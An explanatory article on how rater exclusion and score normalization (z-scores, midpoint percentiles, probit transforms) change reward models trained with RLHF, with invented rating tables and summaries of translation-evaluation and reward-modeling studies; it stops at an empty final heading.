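# How excluding raters and normalizing scores change learned preference models

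## How do people's ratings become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks such as answering a question clearly and politely, where most people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The people who judge are called raters. A reward model learns from their judgments to predict how good an output is, as a single number. A training algorithm then adjusts a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process that developers call post-training (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

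Raters disagree, and they use rating scales differently. So before training, developers decide which raters to drop, which judgments to keep and how to make scores comparable across raters. These choices affect how much each rater's opinion counts in the reward model.

### Collecting and combining judgments

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear example of the standard recipe, the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had used the same method to train models to summarize texts and to continue them in a particular style. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking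 of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which output in each pair the contractor had ranked higher, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well on the reward model.

Some projects instead collect ratings, which score each output on its own. In the invented example below, four raters each score three answers to one prompt from 0 to 100.

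| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Rater 3 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Rater 4 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Raw mean | 65 | 54 | 39.25 |

On the raw means, A wins. Other defensible treatments of the same twelve numbers pick B.

A developer who accepts the means can fit a reward model to them by regression. The model reads a prompt x and an output y and returns a reward r(x, y). Training adjusts it to make the total squared error as small as possible:

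Σ [r(x, y) − mean score of y]²

The other approach turns the ratings into comparisons between pairs of outputs, the kind of data most reward models train on. Lambert describes a simple version that pairs the highest-rated output for a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual tool for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results. It makes the chance of preferring one output to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

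P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. In the table, three of the four raters score A above C. If those four choices were the only data, the best-fitting reward gap between A and C would be the logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds, ln 3, or about 1.10, because σ(1.10) is 75%.

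With thousands of prompts the model cannot store a separate reward for each output, and it has to predict rewards for outputs that nobody has judged. Developers therefore take a language model, replace its final layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to minimize the following loss over all comparisons:

−log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output))

The loss is large when the model gives the rejected output the higher reward. Minimizing the loss finds the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most likely, which is called a maximum-likelihood fit.

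### From the reward model to the policy

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from the model it started as, π_ref:

maximize (average reward) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, a reward gap of 1.10 between two outputs triples the odds of the better one, and with β at 0.5, the same gap multiplies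 those odds by nine.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order. That is enough for generating several answers and keeping the best, but the policy that maximizes the penalized objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Transforming the scores can therefore change the policy even if every ranking stays the same, if it stretches some gaps more than others.

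Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward equals β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every output to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the resulting loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Dropping a rater or reweighting a judgment therefore affects the policy without first changing a reward model.

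### Where raters lose or gain influence

Before collecting any judgments, developers can use a screening test to decide who becomes a rater. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT partly measured agreement with its own researchers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025). After collection, developers can drop all of one rater's judgments, a single judgment, or an output on which raters disagree. They can also normalize the scores, which means applying a transformation intended to make different raters' scores comparable, such as converting them to z-scores or percentiles. Normalization has to come before averaging, because an average no longer records who gave which score. Finally, the statistical model fitted to the ratings can give each rater a separate weight or scale.

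Some of these decisions are easy to miss because they are made when ratings are converted to pairs. In 2022, Anthropic's raters recorded how strongly they preferred one answer over the other. Chalkidis reports that the company discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and counted the rest equally.

It is hard to tell how often large developers rescale individual raters' scores. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that developers sometimes calibrate preference data rater by rater and do not always document or share how they decide. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found little detail on how the companies select raters or filter data. Disclosure also shrank over time. OpenAI described how it hired and screened raters for InstructGPT but added nothing on the subject for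 GPT-4 or later models.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a rater's score for an output of quality q is a + b·q. The offset a is the rater's general leniency, and the slope b is how many points the score changes per unit of quality. When the same rater scores two outputs, the difference between the scores is b times the difference in quality. The offset cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on how lenient the rater is.

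A pooled average offers no such protection when different people score different outputs. Suppose the table contained only rater 2's score of 50 for A and rater 4's score of 62 for C. C would lead by 12 points, even though both raters' full rows show that they prefer A to C. The lead comes entirely from rater 4's tendency to give higher scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe the same problem in reviewing, where a lenient reviewer might never score below 0.6 and a strict one never above 0.4. Random assignment helps very little with one or two raters per output, but with many raters the offsets tend to balance out.

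When every rater scores every item, as in the full table, offsets don't change the order of the means. Raising all of rater 4's scores by 20 points, for example, would raise every mean by 5. Slopes still matter. Rater 1's scores span 90 points, while those of raters 2, 3 and 4 span 20, 10 and 8, so rater 1 has far more influence on the differences between the means than any other rater.

Comparisons also remove that imbalance, but they discard the size of each preference. Rater 1 puts A above C by 90 points and rater 4 does so by 8, yet each preference becomes one vote. Nothing is lost if rater 1 simply likes big numbers, but if rater 1 has seen that C is dangerous nonsense, the conversion removes the most useful fact in the table. Pairs built from the raw means behave differently because those means already include the raters' offsets and slopes.

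Wang and Shah prove that scores can contain useful information beyond a ranking, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In the case they study, two items each get one score, from different reviewers whose scales may be distorted in any way that preserves order. Picking the higher-scored item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores always beats a coin toss, if only slightly, while always picking the higher-scored item is not guaranteed to. Their result concerns careful work such as peer review. For quick paid tasks, they concede that scores and rankings may not agree, and that rankings are often easier to give.

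A comparison also gives little information about the kind of person who made it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that when raters want different things, choices between two outputs are not enough to identify their mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more are necessary.

Adding the same number to every reward changes no Bradley–Terry probability, so the reward model's scores can be shifted by any constant. This constant is separate from a rater's offset, though the two are easy to confuse. After training their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues shifted its scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. They called this step normalizing, but it did not change the raters' relative influence on the model.

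### Three causes of disagreement

Even screened raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat. Ouyang and colleagues still found that they agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model explains all disagreement between raters in the same way. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, every output has one true value, each rater perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases toward two outputs is a random draw from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The model therefore treats a slip of the mouse and a moral objection alike, as random draws. In practice, disagreement has at least three causes, which call for different treatment.

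Ratings can be unreliable because raters are careless or because they honestly have nothing to base a score on. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, for cases where someone had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 repeats that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 25 to people who had no real opinion to report, though the sample is small and the classification is their own. They add that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so those checks would not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state during the work also shifts the labels. If many raters shift the same way, averaging will not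 remove the error.

People also use the scale differently. Two raters who see the same qualities in an answer can give it different scores because one is lenient or avoids the extremes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly points out that people who apply different cut-offs can reach different verdicts even when each person's judgments are coherent.

Finally, raters may want different things. For example, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes some disagreement to plural values or to ambiguity in the text, neither of which is a measurement error. Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently if asked twice,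 so they would pass a consistency check, and their scores would look just like a difference in values.

The causes are also hard to separate in the data. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Excluding inconsistent raters in order to remove careless ones would therefore raise the pooled harm rating. But part of this difference may come from how raters use the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study's basic threshold for inconsistency was a gap of 15 points, which Rater 4 in the table could never reach because their scores all lie within 8 points.

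Each row of the table has more than one possible explanation. Rater 1 may hold strong, well-founded views, or may spread any set of answers across the whole scale. Rater 3, the only one who placed C above A, may value something the others overlook, or may have clicked without reading. Rater 4 may think the three answers are nearly equal, or may use a narrow band of numbers for everything. Carelessness is a reason to drop a rater, and a personal way of using the scale is a reason to convert the scores. If the raters value different things, the scores are sound as they stand, and someone has to decide how much weight to give them. The twelve scores don't show which case applies, so every method of cleaning or rescaling them relies on a guess.

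## What does converting each rater's scores to z-scores change?

A z-score gives a rating's position among the other ratings from the same person:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is meant to remove the rater's offset. The standard deviation measures how widely the rater's scores spread around that mean, and dividing by it is meant to remove the slope. Rater 2 in the table gave scores of 50, 60 and 40, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 8.2. The 60 therefore becomes 10 / 8.2, or 1.22. (Some training algorithms apply the same formula to rewards while they train the policy, which is a separate operation.)

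| | Raw standard deviation | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 37.4 | 1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| Rater 2 | 8.2 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Rater 3 | 4.1 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Rater 4 | 3.3 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Mean z-score | | 0.33 | 0.55 | −0.88 |

Converting each rater's scores to z-scores puts B ahead of A. In the raw scores, A led by 11 points on average because rater 1's 60-point preference for A outweighed the 10-point preferences of raters 2 and 3 for B. In z-scores, rater 1 prefers A by 1.60 and rater 3 prefers B by 2.45. Rater 4's 4-point gap between A and B now counts exactly as much as rater 2's 10-point gap.

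Every rater's z-scores have the same variance, but this does not necessarily give raters equal influence. Z-scores also preserve the relative sizes of a rater's preferences, which comparisons discard. Rater 1 scored A 60 points above B and B 30 points above C, and after conversion the first gap is still twice the second.

B's win depends on C, however, because a z-score depends on what else the rater judged. If nobody had scored C, each rater's two remaining scores would become +1 and −1. Two raters prefer A and two prefer B, so A and B would tie. With raw scores, A leads B by 11 points whether or not C is scored.

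### When raters judge different outputs

Suppose two raters have identical standards but receive different batches. The first scores three good answers 70, 80 and 90, and the second scores three bad answers 10, 20 and 30. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The bad answer that scored 30 now ties with the good answer that scored 90 and ranks above the one that scored 80. A reward model trained by regression on these z-scores would learn to rate the two batches as equally good.

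Knowles (2021) explains in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that when two raters judge separate sets of items, a higher average may come from a more lenient rater, better items, or both. The scores alone don't show which. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same weakness as subtracting the mean, because a batch of similar answers produces a narrow spread no matter who scores it.

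Converting scores to z-scores does less damage when one rater scores all the outputs for a prompt and the developer only compares outputs within that prompt. The conversion never changes the order of one rater's scores, so each rater's own comparisons stay the same.

Knowles tested how much batches matter at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs a yearly contest in which people score translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers rank the competing systems by average z-score. In 2018 raters judged isolated sentences, and almost every batch of about 100 included all the systems. From 2019 many raters scored sentences in the context of a whole document, and a batch often had room for only some of the systems. One rating platform also gave each batch its own rater ID, so its z-scores compared a translation only with others in the same batch.

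Knowles recalculated the z-scores and rankings from past evaluations after removing the scores for human translations, which raters had seen alongside the machine ones. This changed the order of the remaining systems in 18 of 25 rankings based on documents and 4 of 21 based on isolated sentences. Removing the best system instead changed 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings. Many of the changes were swaps between systems of similar quality, but the z-scores caused them, because removing one system's scores doesn't change another system's raw average.

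Knowles also picked out a dramatic example, the 2020 ranking for English to German. Knowles kept the human translations in the data but divided their scores by progressively larger numbers. At first, a system called AFRL was slightly ahead of one called PROMT_NMT. Although neither system's raw scores changed, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead.

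Raw averages can also mislead here, because a system gains if it happens to draw lenient raters. Knowles suggests having everyone score a shared set of items, called a calibration set, and computing each rater's mean and standard deviation from those scores. If both raters in the invented example averaged 50 on such a set, with a standard deviation of 20, the first rater's 80 would become 1.5 and the second rater's 20 would become −1.5, preserving the difference in quality.

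WMT collected calibration sets in 2022. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that the median English–Japanese rater scored 800 sentences beyond the 100 shared calibration sentences, so calibration took up about a ninth of the rater's work. It would take up a larger share for people who rate less. Knowles also warned that calibration may work poorly if people use the scale differently when the mix of items changes.

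### When a rater's scores barely vary

Z-scores can also exaggerate differences that mean almost nothing. A rater who gives four outputs 50, 50, 50 and 51 has a standard deviation of 0.43, so the 51 becomes 1.73. Scores of 50, 50, 50 and 100 produce the same four z-scores. The highest z-score that any one of four ratings can reach is 1.73, so a one-point difference counts as the strongest opinion the rater could have expressed.

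If the fourth score had also been 50, the standard deviation would have been zero and the z-scores would have been undefined. WMT removes raters whose scores never vary, so a one-point difference on one item can determine whether a rater has no influence or the same variance as everyone else.

Real raters come close to this case. One person in the WMT calibration data gave 100 sentences scores between 83 and 87, with 51 of them at exactly 85. Other people scored the same sentences across most of the scale, so the sentences themselves don't explain the narrow range. This rater's standard deviation is 0.78, so one point equals 1.29 standard deviations. A rater with a standard deviation of 25 would need to move the slider 32 points for the same effect. Knowles and Lo note that one point on such a slider may be only six pixels wide.

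It's hard to tell whether this rater's small differences reflect careful judgments expressed timidly or tiny variations in where the person let go of the slider. Stretching the differences is right if they reflect careful judgments, and the formula treats every rater's scores as if they do.

### Small samples and uneven distributions

Even a rater who uses the scale normally may give too few ratings for a reliable conversion. With four independent ratings, the estimated mean is typically off by about half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 40%. With 200 ratings, these errors fall to about 0.07 standard deviations and 5%. A person who happened to rate four similar answers can thus have large z-scores by chance. One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimates for people with few ratings toward the population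 average.

Converting to z-scores also changes only the center and width of a rater's distribution, not its shape. If a generous rater on a 1-to-5 scale gives nine answers a 5 and one answer a 1, each 5 becomes 0.33 and the 1 becomes −3. If a stricter rater gives nine 1s and a single 5, that 5 becomes 3, nine times the value of a 5 from the generous rater. The generous rater can therefore lower an answer's score much more than they can raise it.

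Knowles and Lo found that the shape of raters' score distributions differed greatly, even among people who had scored the same sentences. Some raters gave mostly very high or very low scores, and others used only a few points on the scale. One rater scored 53 sentences between 98 and 100, 31 sentences between 66 and 69, and most of the rest between 31 and 34. Those clusters lay near labeled marks on the slider, so the design of the screen had influenced the scores, and rescaling can't undo that influence. *ReasonEdit* (2026) trains a reward model on 1-to-5 ratings of critiques of image edits. It calls z-scores "not ideal" for such uneven, discrete scores and uses percentiles and a probit transform instead.

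### Do z-scores make rankings more repeatable?

Despite these problems, z-scores can make the results of a rating study more repeatable. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used nearly 140,000 ratings of English–German and English–Chinese translations. Professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese, marked errors in each translation, and a formula turned the errors into a penalty score. Harsh raters give larger penalties, so they have more influence on a raw average than lenient ones.

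The researchers repeatedly drew small simulated studies from this data and ranked the translation systems in each one. They then measured how often a second study agreed with every statistically significant difference in the first. They compared four treatments of the scores:

- Raw scores left each rater's penalties unchanged.
- Mean normalization multiplied each rater's scores by a constant so that everyone had the same average.
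- Error normalization started from mean-normalized scores and then gave more influence to raters who had marked more errors. It assumes that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones.
- Z-scores equalized both the average and the spread.

Mean normalization suits penalties, where harsher raters tend to have both higher averages and larger differences. It would work badly on the invented ratings table, where Rater 1 has the lowest mean but the widest spread. Raising that mean would widen the spread further and increase A's lead over B from 11 points to 15.5.

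Z-scores gave the most repeatable rankings, but often by a small margin in well-designed studies, where one rater scored every system's translation of a given document and all raters did equal amounts of work. Z-scores helped much more when raters had very unequal workloads or when different raters scored different systems' translations of the same document. In the second case, mean normalization helped slightly less than z-scores did, and error normalization hardly helped.

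In some comparisons, how translations were assigned to raters mattered more than whether scores were converted to z-scores. For English–German, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled repeatability compared with random assignment. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, since z-scores help most in studies that don't follow their other recommendations. A developer collecting ratings for a reward model could likewise have one person score all the answers to a prompt.

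Repeatability also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Ranking systems alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing variation might push a ranking away from the true order. They also used a small group of highly trained raters, so their results may not apply to large groups of casual raters.

### What happens when a model learns from z-scores?

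Researchers now use z-scores on ratings of language-model answers too. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 people to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 while varying how accurate and focused the answers were, how fast the text appeared and where it paused. They converted the 15,768 ratings to z-scores, removed 594 as unreliable and rescaled the rest to the original range. They then used the averages of the normalized scores as data for a model that predicts user satisfaction. They did not test whether z-scores helped.

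*MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test, from machine translation. The researchers trained a language model to predict people's ratings of translations, much as a reward model predicts ratings of answers. They used WMT scores from hundreds of mostly non-expert raters, either raw or converted to z-scores, and compared the model's predictions with professional translators' scores. In the table below, correlations are multiplied by 100, accuracies are percentages, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

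| Agreement with professionals | English–German, raw | English–German, z-scores | Chinese–English, raw | Chinese–English, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across single translations | 43.5 | 47.1 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
| Pair accuracy for translations of one text | 60.0 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Correlation across whole systems | 90.8 | 85.6 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Pair accuracy for whole systems | 83.3 | 81.6 | 89.4 | 85.4 |

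Z-scores improved the correlation across single translations, but the model became no better at choosing between two translations of the same text, which is the task most like a reward model's usual one of ranking answers to one prompt. Agreement about whole systems fell, although the drop in English–German pair accuracy is about the size of the variation between training runs. One possible explanation is the batch problem, in which z-scores erase real differences in quality, but the experiment didn't test for it.

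The z-scores ranged from about −17 to 5. On a 100-point scale, a z-score of −17 requires a standard deviation of less than 6 points, so the rater must have scored most translations within a narrow band and at least one far below it. Juraska and colleagues limited all z-scores to between −1 and 1 to keep such outliers from dominating training. This raised the Chinese–English correlation across single translations to 45.1, barely changed the English–German one, and worsened the English–German results for whole systems.

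Converting the professional translators' scores to z-scores reduced accuracy on single translations in both language pairs. The researchers suggest that the batch problem may be the cause, because there were few raters and each had scored different documents. The test also compared predictions with raw professional scores, which may have disadvantaged the z-scored version. Two years later, Google's translation team was still using both z-scores and raw scores. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained first on limited z-scores from mostly non-expert raters, then on the raw form of those ratings mixed with raw professional scores.

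*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that covered every step from collecting ratings to training a policy. Sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English translations on a 5-point scale, and another 14 compared the same translations in pairs. The students judged some items twice, which let the researchers check each person's consistency.

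The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Converting the ratings to z-scores raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant improvement. Alpha for the comparisons was 0.24. The researchers then kept only the 8 of 16 raters who were most self-consistent, which raised alpha for the z-scored ratings to 0.51. Keeping the 5 most self-consistent of the 14 people who made comparisons raised alpha for the comparisons to 0.39.

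Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on the z-scored ratings and on the comparisons, and used each to train a translation policy. They checked each reward model by correlating its scores with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference translation, where a more negative correlation is better. They scored the policies with BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference translation.

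| Training data | Agreement between raters (alpha) | Reward model's correlation with edits | Policy's BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human feedback | | | 27.0 |
| Comparisons, all 14 raters | 0.24 | −0.131 | 27.8 |
| Comparisons, 5 consistent raters | 0.39 | −0.126 | |
| Z-scored ratings, all 16 raters | 0.28 | −0.219 | 28.1 |
| Z-scored ratings, 8 consistent raters | 0.51 | −0.234 | 28.1 |

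Dropping half the raters nearly doubled agreement on the ratings, but it improved the reward model only slightly and left the policy's score unchanged. For the comparisons, dropping raters made the reward model slightly worse. Higher agreement was therefore a poor predictor of model quality. Dropping raters also left fewer judgments per translation, which may have offset some of the benefit.

The ratings produced a better reward model than the comparisons, but z-scores probably don't explain the difference. Ratings also did better when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced people with an automatic scoring formula, which left no differences between raters to correct. They did not train a policy on the unconverted human ratings, so their experiment doesn't test whether the conversion improved the translations.

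## What do percentile and probit transforms change?

Unlike z-scores, percentiles change the shape of a rater's distribution, because they replace each score with its position among the rater's other scores. *ReasonEdit* applied percentiles to ratings of 113,898 critiques, in which nine AI models judged edited images, for example whether an image editor had really added a bird under a plane. Five trained raters scored each critique from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. *ReasonEdit* then dropped one rater, who gave nearly everything a high score, and converted the other four raters' scores into training targets for a reward model.

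### From five-point scores to training targets

For each rater, the researchers first calculated the share of scores at or below each point x on the scale:

P(x) = C(x) / N

N is the number of critiques the rater scored, and C(x) is the number that received x or less. On its own, this formula gives every rater's 5 a value of 1, however often the rater uses it. The researchers therefore moved each score to the middle of its own band, starting from P(0) = 0:

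P′(x) = P(x − 1) + [P(x) − P(x − 1)] / 2

P′(x) is the midpoint percentile, which equals the share of the rater's scores below x plus half the share equal to x. The researchers averaged it across the four raters and applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹:

target = Φ⁻¹(average P′)

The probit transform converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.975 becomes 1.96.

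Suppose one rater gives 60% of critiques a 5 and another gives 5% of them a 5. The generous rater's 5 becomes a percentile of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the strict rater's 5 becomes 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. If both give a critique a 5, its average percentile is 0.8375, which the probit transform converts to a target of about 0.98.

The same steps turn the invented ratings table into the following numbers.

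| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Rater 2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Rater 3 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Rater 4 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Average percentile | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| After the probit | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.67 |

B wins, as it did with z-scores, and as before A and B would tie if nobody had scored C.

### What percentiles discard

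Midpoint percentiles keep only each rater's order and ties. In Rater 1's scores, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but percentiles make the two gaps equal. Scores of 32, 31 and 30 would have produced the same percentiles.

Converting scores to percentiles limits the damage from extreme scores. A percentile can never be more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so percentiles need no cap like the one on the MetricX-23 z-scores.

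Percentiles can leave a lopsided distribution lopsided. The generous rater from the previous section gives nine answers a 5 and one answer a 1. The 5s become 0.55 and the 1 becomes 0.05, so the low score is still nine times as far from 0.5 as the high ones. For a rater who uses only two different scores, percentiles and z-scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling.

The batch problem also remains, because a rater's midpoint percentiles always average exactly 0.5, however good or bad the batch was. ReasonEdit avoided this because every rater scored every critique, but a project that splits its outputs among raters is exposed to it. In the extreme case that Wang and Shah studied, where each reviewer scores a single item, every score becomes 0.5, so their rule could no longer use the scores to pick the better item.

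Percentiles also remove the meaning the instructions gave to each score. ReasonEdit's raters were told to give a 1 for accuracy if a critique contained major factual errors, and a 5 if it had no invented details. After conversion, a target of 0 means only that a critique was about average for this collection. An average critique would still have received a target near 0 if most critiques had contained major errors.

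### Raters who repeat the same score

Unlike z-scores, midpoint percentiles have a lower variance for raters who repeat themselves. If p is the share of items that receive a particular score, the variance of the rater's percentiles is

(1 − sum of p³ over all the scores used) / 12

If a rater uses all five points equally often, their percentile scores have a variance of 0.080. If a rater gives 95% of items a 5 and the rest a 4, the variance is about 0.012, roughly a seventh as much. Raters who rarely distinguish between items therefore lose influence automatically.

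The formula depends on how often scores repeat, though, not on how far apart they are. For the translation rater who scored 100 sentences between 83 and 87, percentiles would still have at least three-quarters of the maximum variance, so the transform would stretch that rater's tiny differences almost as far as other raters' large ones.

It is therefore unclear whether ReasonEdit needed to drop its fifth rater. The paper describes the rater's scores as mostly high with "negligible variance" but gives no numerical cutoff. Near-constant scores can be a sign of carelessness, but converting them to percentiles would already have removed the rater's leniency and most of the rater's influence. Suppose the rater gave 95% of critiques a 5 and the rest a 4. Those scores would become percentiles of 0.525 and 0.025. If a critique's percentiles averaged 0.80 among the other four raters, its probit target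 would be 0.84. Including a 5 from the fifth rater would lower the target to 0.66, and including a 4 would lower it to 0.37.

Critiques that the fifth rater scored 5 would all shift toward the middle but stay in the same order. The transform would mainly affect the few that got a 4. Keeping the rater would have helped if those 4s marked real flaws and hurt if they were accidents. The researchers did not report testing this. They later used the fifth rater's feedback when they checked and revised the critiques that their policy would learn to imitate, so this rater still influenced the final model somewhat.

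The other four raters may also have worked quickly. They spent about 900 hours on scoring, according to the appendix. If that is their combined total, they took about seven seconds per critique to look at two images, read the instruction and the critique, and choose three scores. If each spent 900 hours, they took about 28 seconds.

Constant raters are common in the data used by recommender systems, which suggest films or books from people's past ratings. Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Flatter is better*, found that more than half the users in one DVD dataset had given every item the same score. Midpoint percentiles turn all these users' ratings into 0.5. The researchers therefore added a few artificial ratings for each user at every point on the scale, calculated the percentiles, and then deleted the artificial ratings. With two artificial ratings at each point on a five-point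 scale, three 5s from one person each become 0.81 instead of 0.5, while three 3s stay at 0.5. The adjustment gets smaller as a user gives more real ratings. For someone who has given a hundred 5s, each one becomes 0.54.

### Averaging before or after the probit

The probit transform stretches the ends of the scale. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile adds 0.13 to the target, while moving from the 94th to the 99th adds 0.77. The effect depends on whether the transform comes before or after the averaging.

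ReasonEdit averages the four raters' scores before applying the probit. A higher average always produces a higher target, so the probit changes the gaps between critiques but not their order. Each rater can move the average by at most 0.25, no matter how extreme their opinion is.

A developer could instead apply the probit to each rater's percentiles and average the results. That would have raised the target in the earlier example of two 5s from 0.98 to 1.24, because the strict rater's 5 would count as 1.96 and the generous rater's as only 0.52. It can also change which output wins:

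| | First rater's percentile | Second rater's percentile | Average first, then probit | Probit first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| Output Y | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Averaging first favors Y, which both people like, while applying the probit first favors X, which one person finds outstanding and the other finds average. On the invented ratings table, both methods rank B highest.

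ReasonEdit used the probit with the stated aim of producing normally distributed targets. Averaging the raters' percentiles first works against that aim, because disagreement pulls the averages toward 0.5 and leaves fewer extreme values than a standard normal distribution has.

### Ridits and Thurstone's scale

ReasonEdit cites no earlier source for either step, but both are old. The midpoint percentile is the same calculation as the ridit, which Irwin Bross proposed in 1958 for data in ordered categories. The name comes from "relative to an identified distribution", by which Bross meant the distribution of a reference group chosen by the analyst. The reference group's ridits average 0.5, while another group's can average more or less. In ReasonEdit, each rater's own scores serve as the reference, so every rater averages 0.5. A single reference distribution for all raters would preserve differences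 between good and bad batches, but also between lenient and strict raters.

Psychologists had been converting shares into points on a bell curve for longer. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which turns the share of people's judgments that favor one item over another into a distance between the two. In its simplest form, the law is:

distance = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share of judgments favoring the first item)

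If 75% of judgments favor the first item, the distance is 0.95, where one unit is the typical variation in a person's impression of a single item from one occasion to the next. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) extends the method to rankings by using them to calculate how often each item would beat each of the others, then applying the 1927 formula.

ReasonEdit applies the same conversion to a different kind of share. Thurstone counted judgments about two particular items, while a midpoint percentile is based on how many other items the same rater scored lower. The bell curve in ReasonEdit therefore describes the variation in quality across all the critiques, whereas Thurstone used it to describe the variation in people's impressions of one item. Edward Thorndike described a closer match in *Mental and Social Measurements* (1913). He imagined ranking 1,000 people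 by how finely they could tell sounds apart, then converting each person's position into an amount by assuming that the ability roughly follows a bell curve.

Thurstone thought it safe to assume a bell curve for a group of judges only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". The same warning applies to reward data, where averaging hides such a split. A critique that two raters place at 0.95 and two at 0.05 gets a target of 0, the same as one that all four consider average.

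Thurstone also warned that extreme shares are less reliable. If 99% of judgments favor one item and 55% favor another, with equal numbers of judgments, the first share's position on the bell curve has about three times the margin of error. Thurstone corrected for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the 99% share about a ninth of the weight of the 55% share. ReasonEdit's targets have no such weights, although the probit also stretches their extremes.

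### How strong is the evidence for percentiles?

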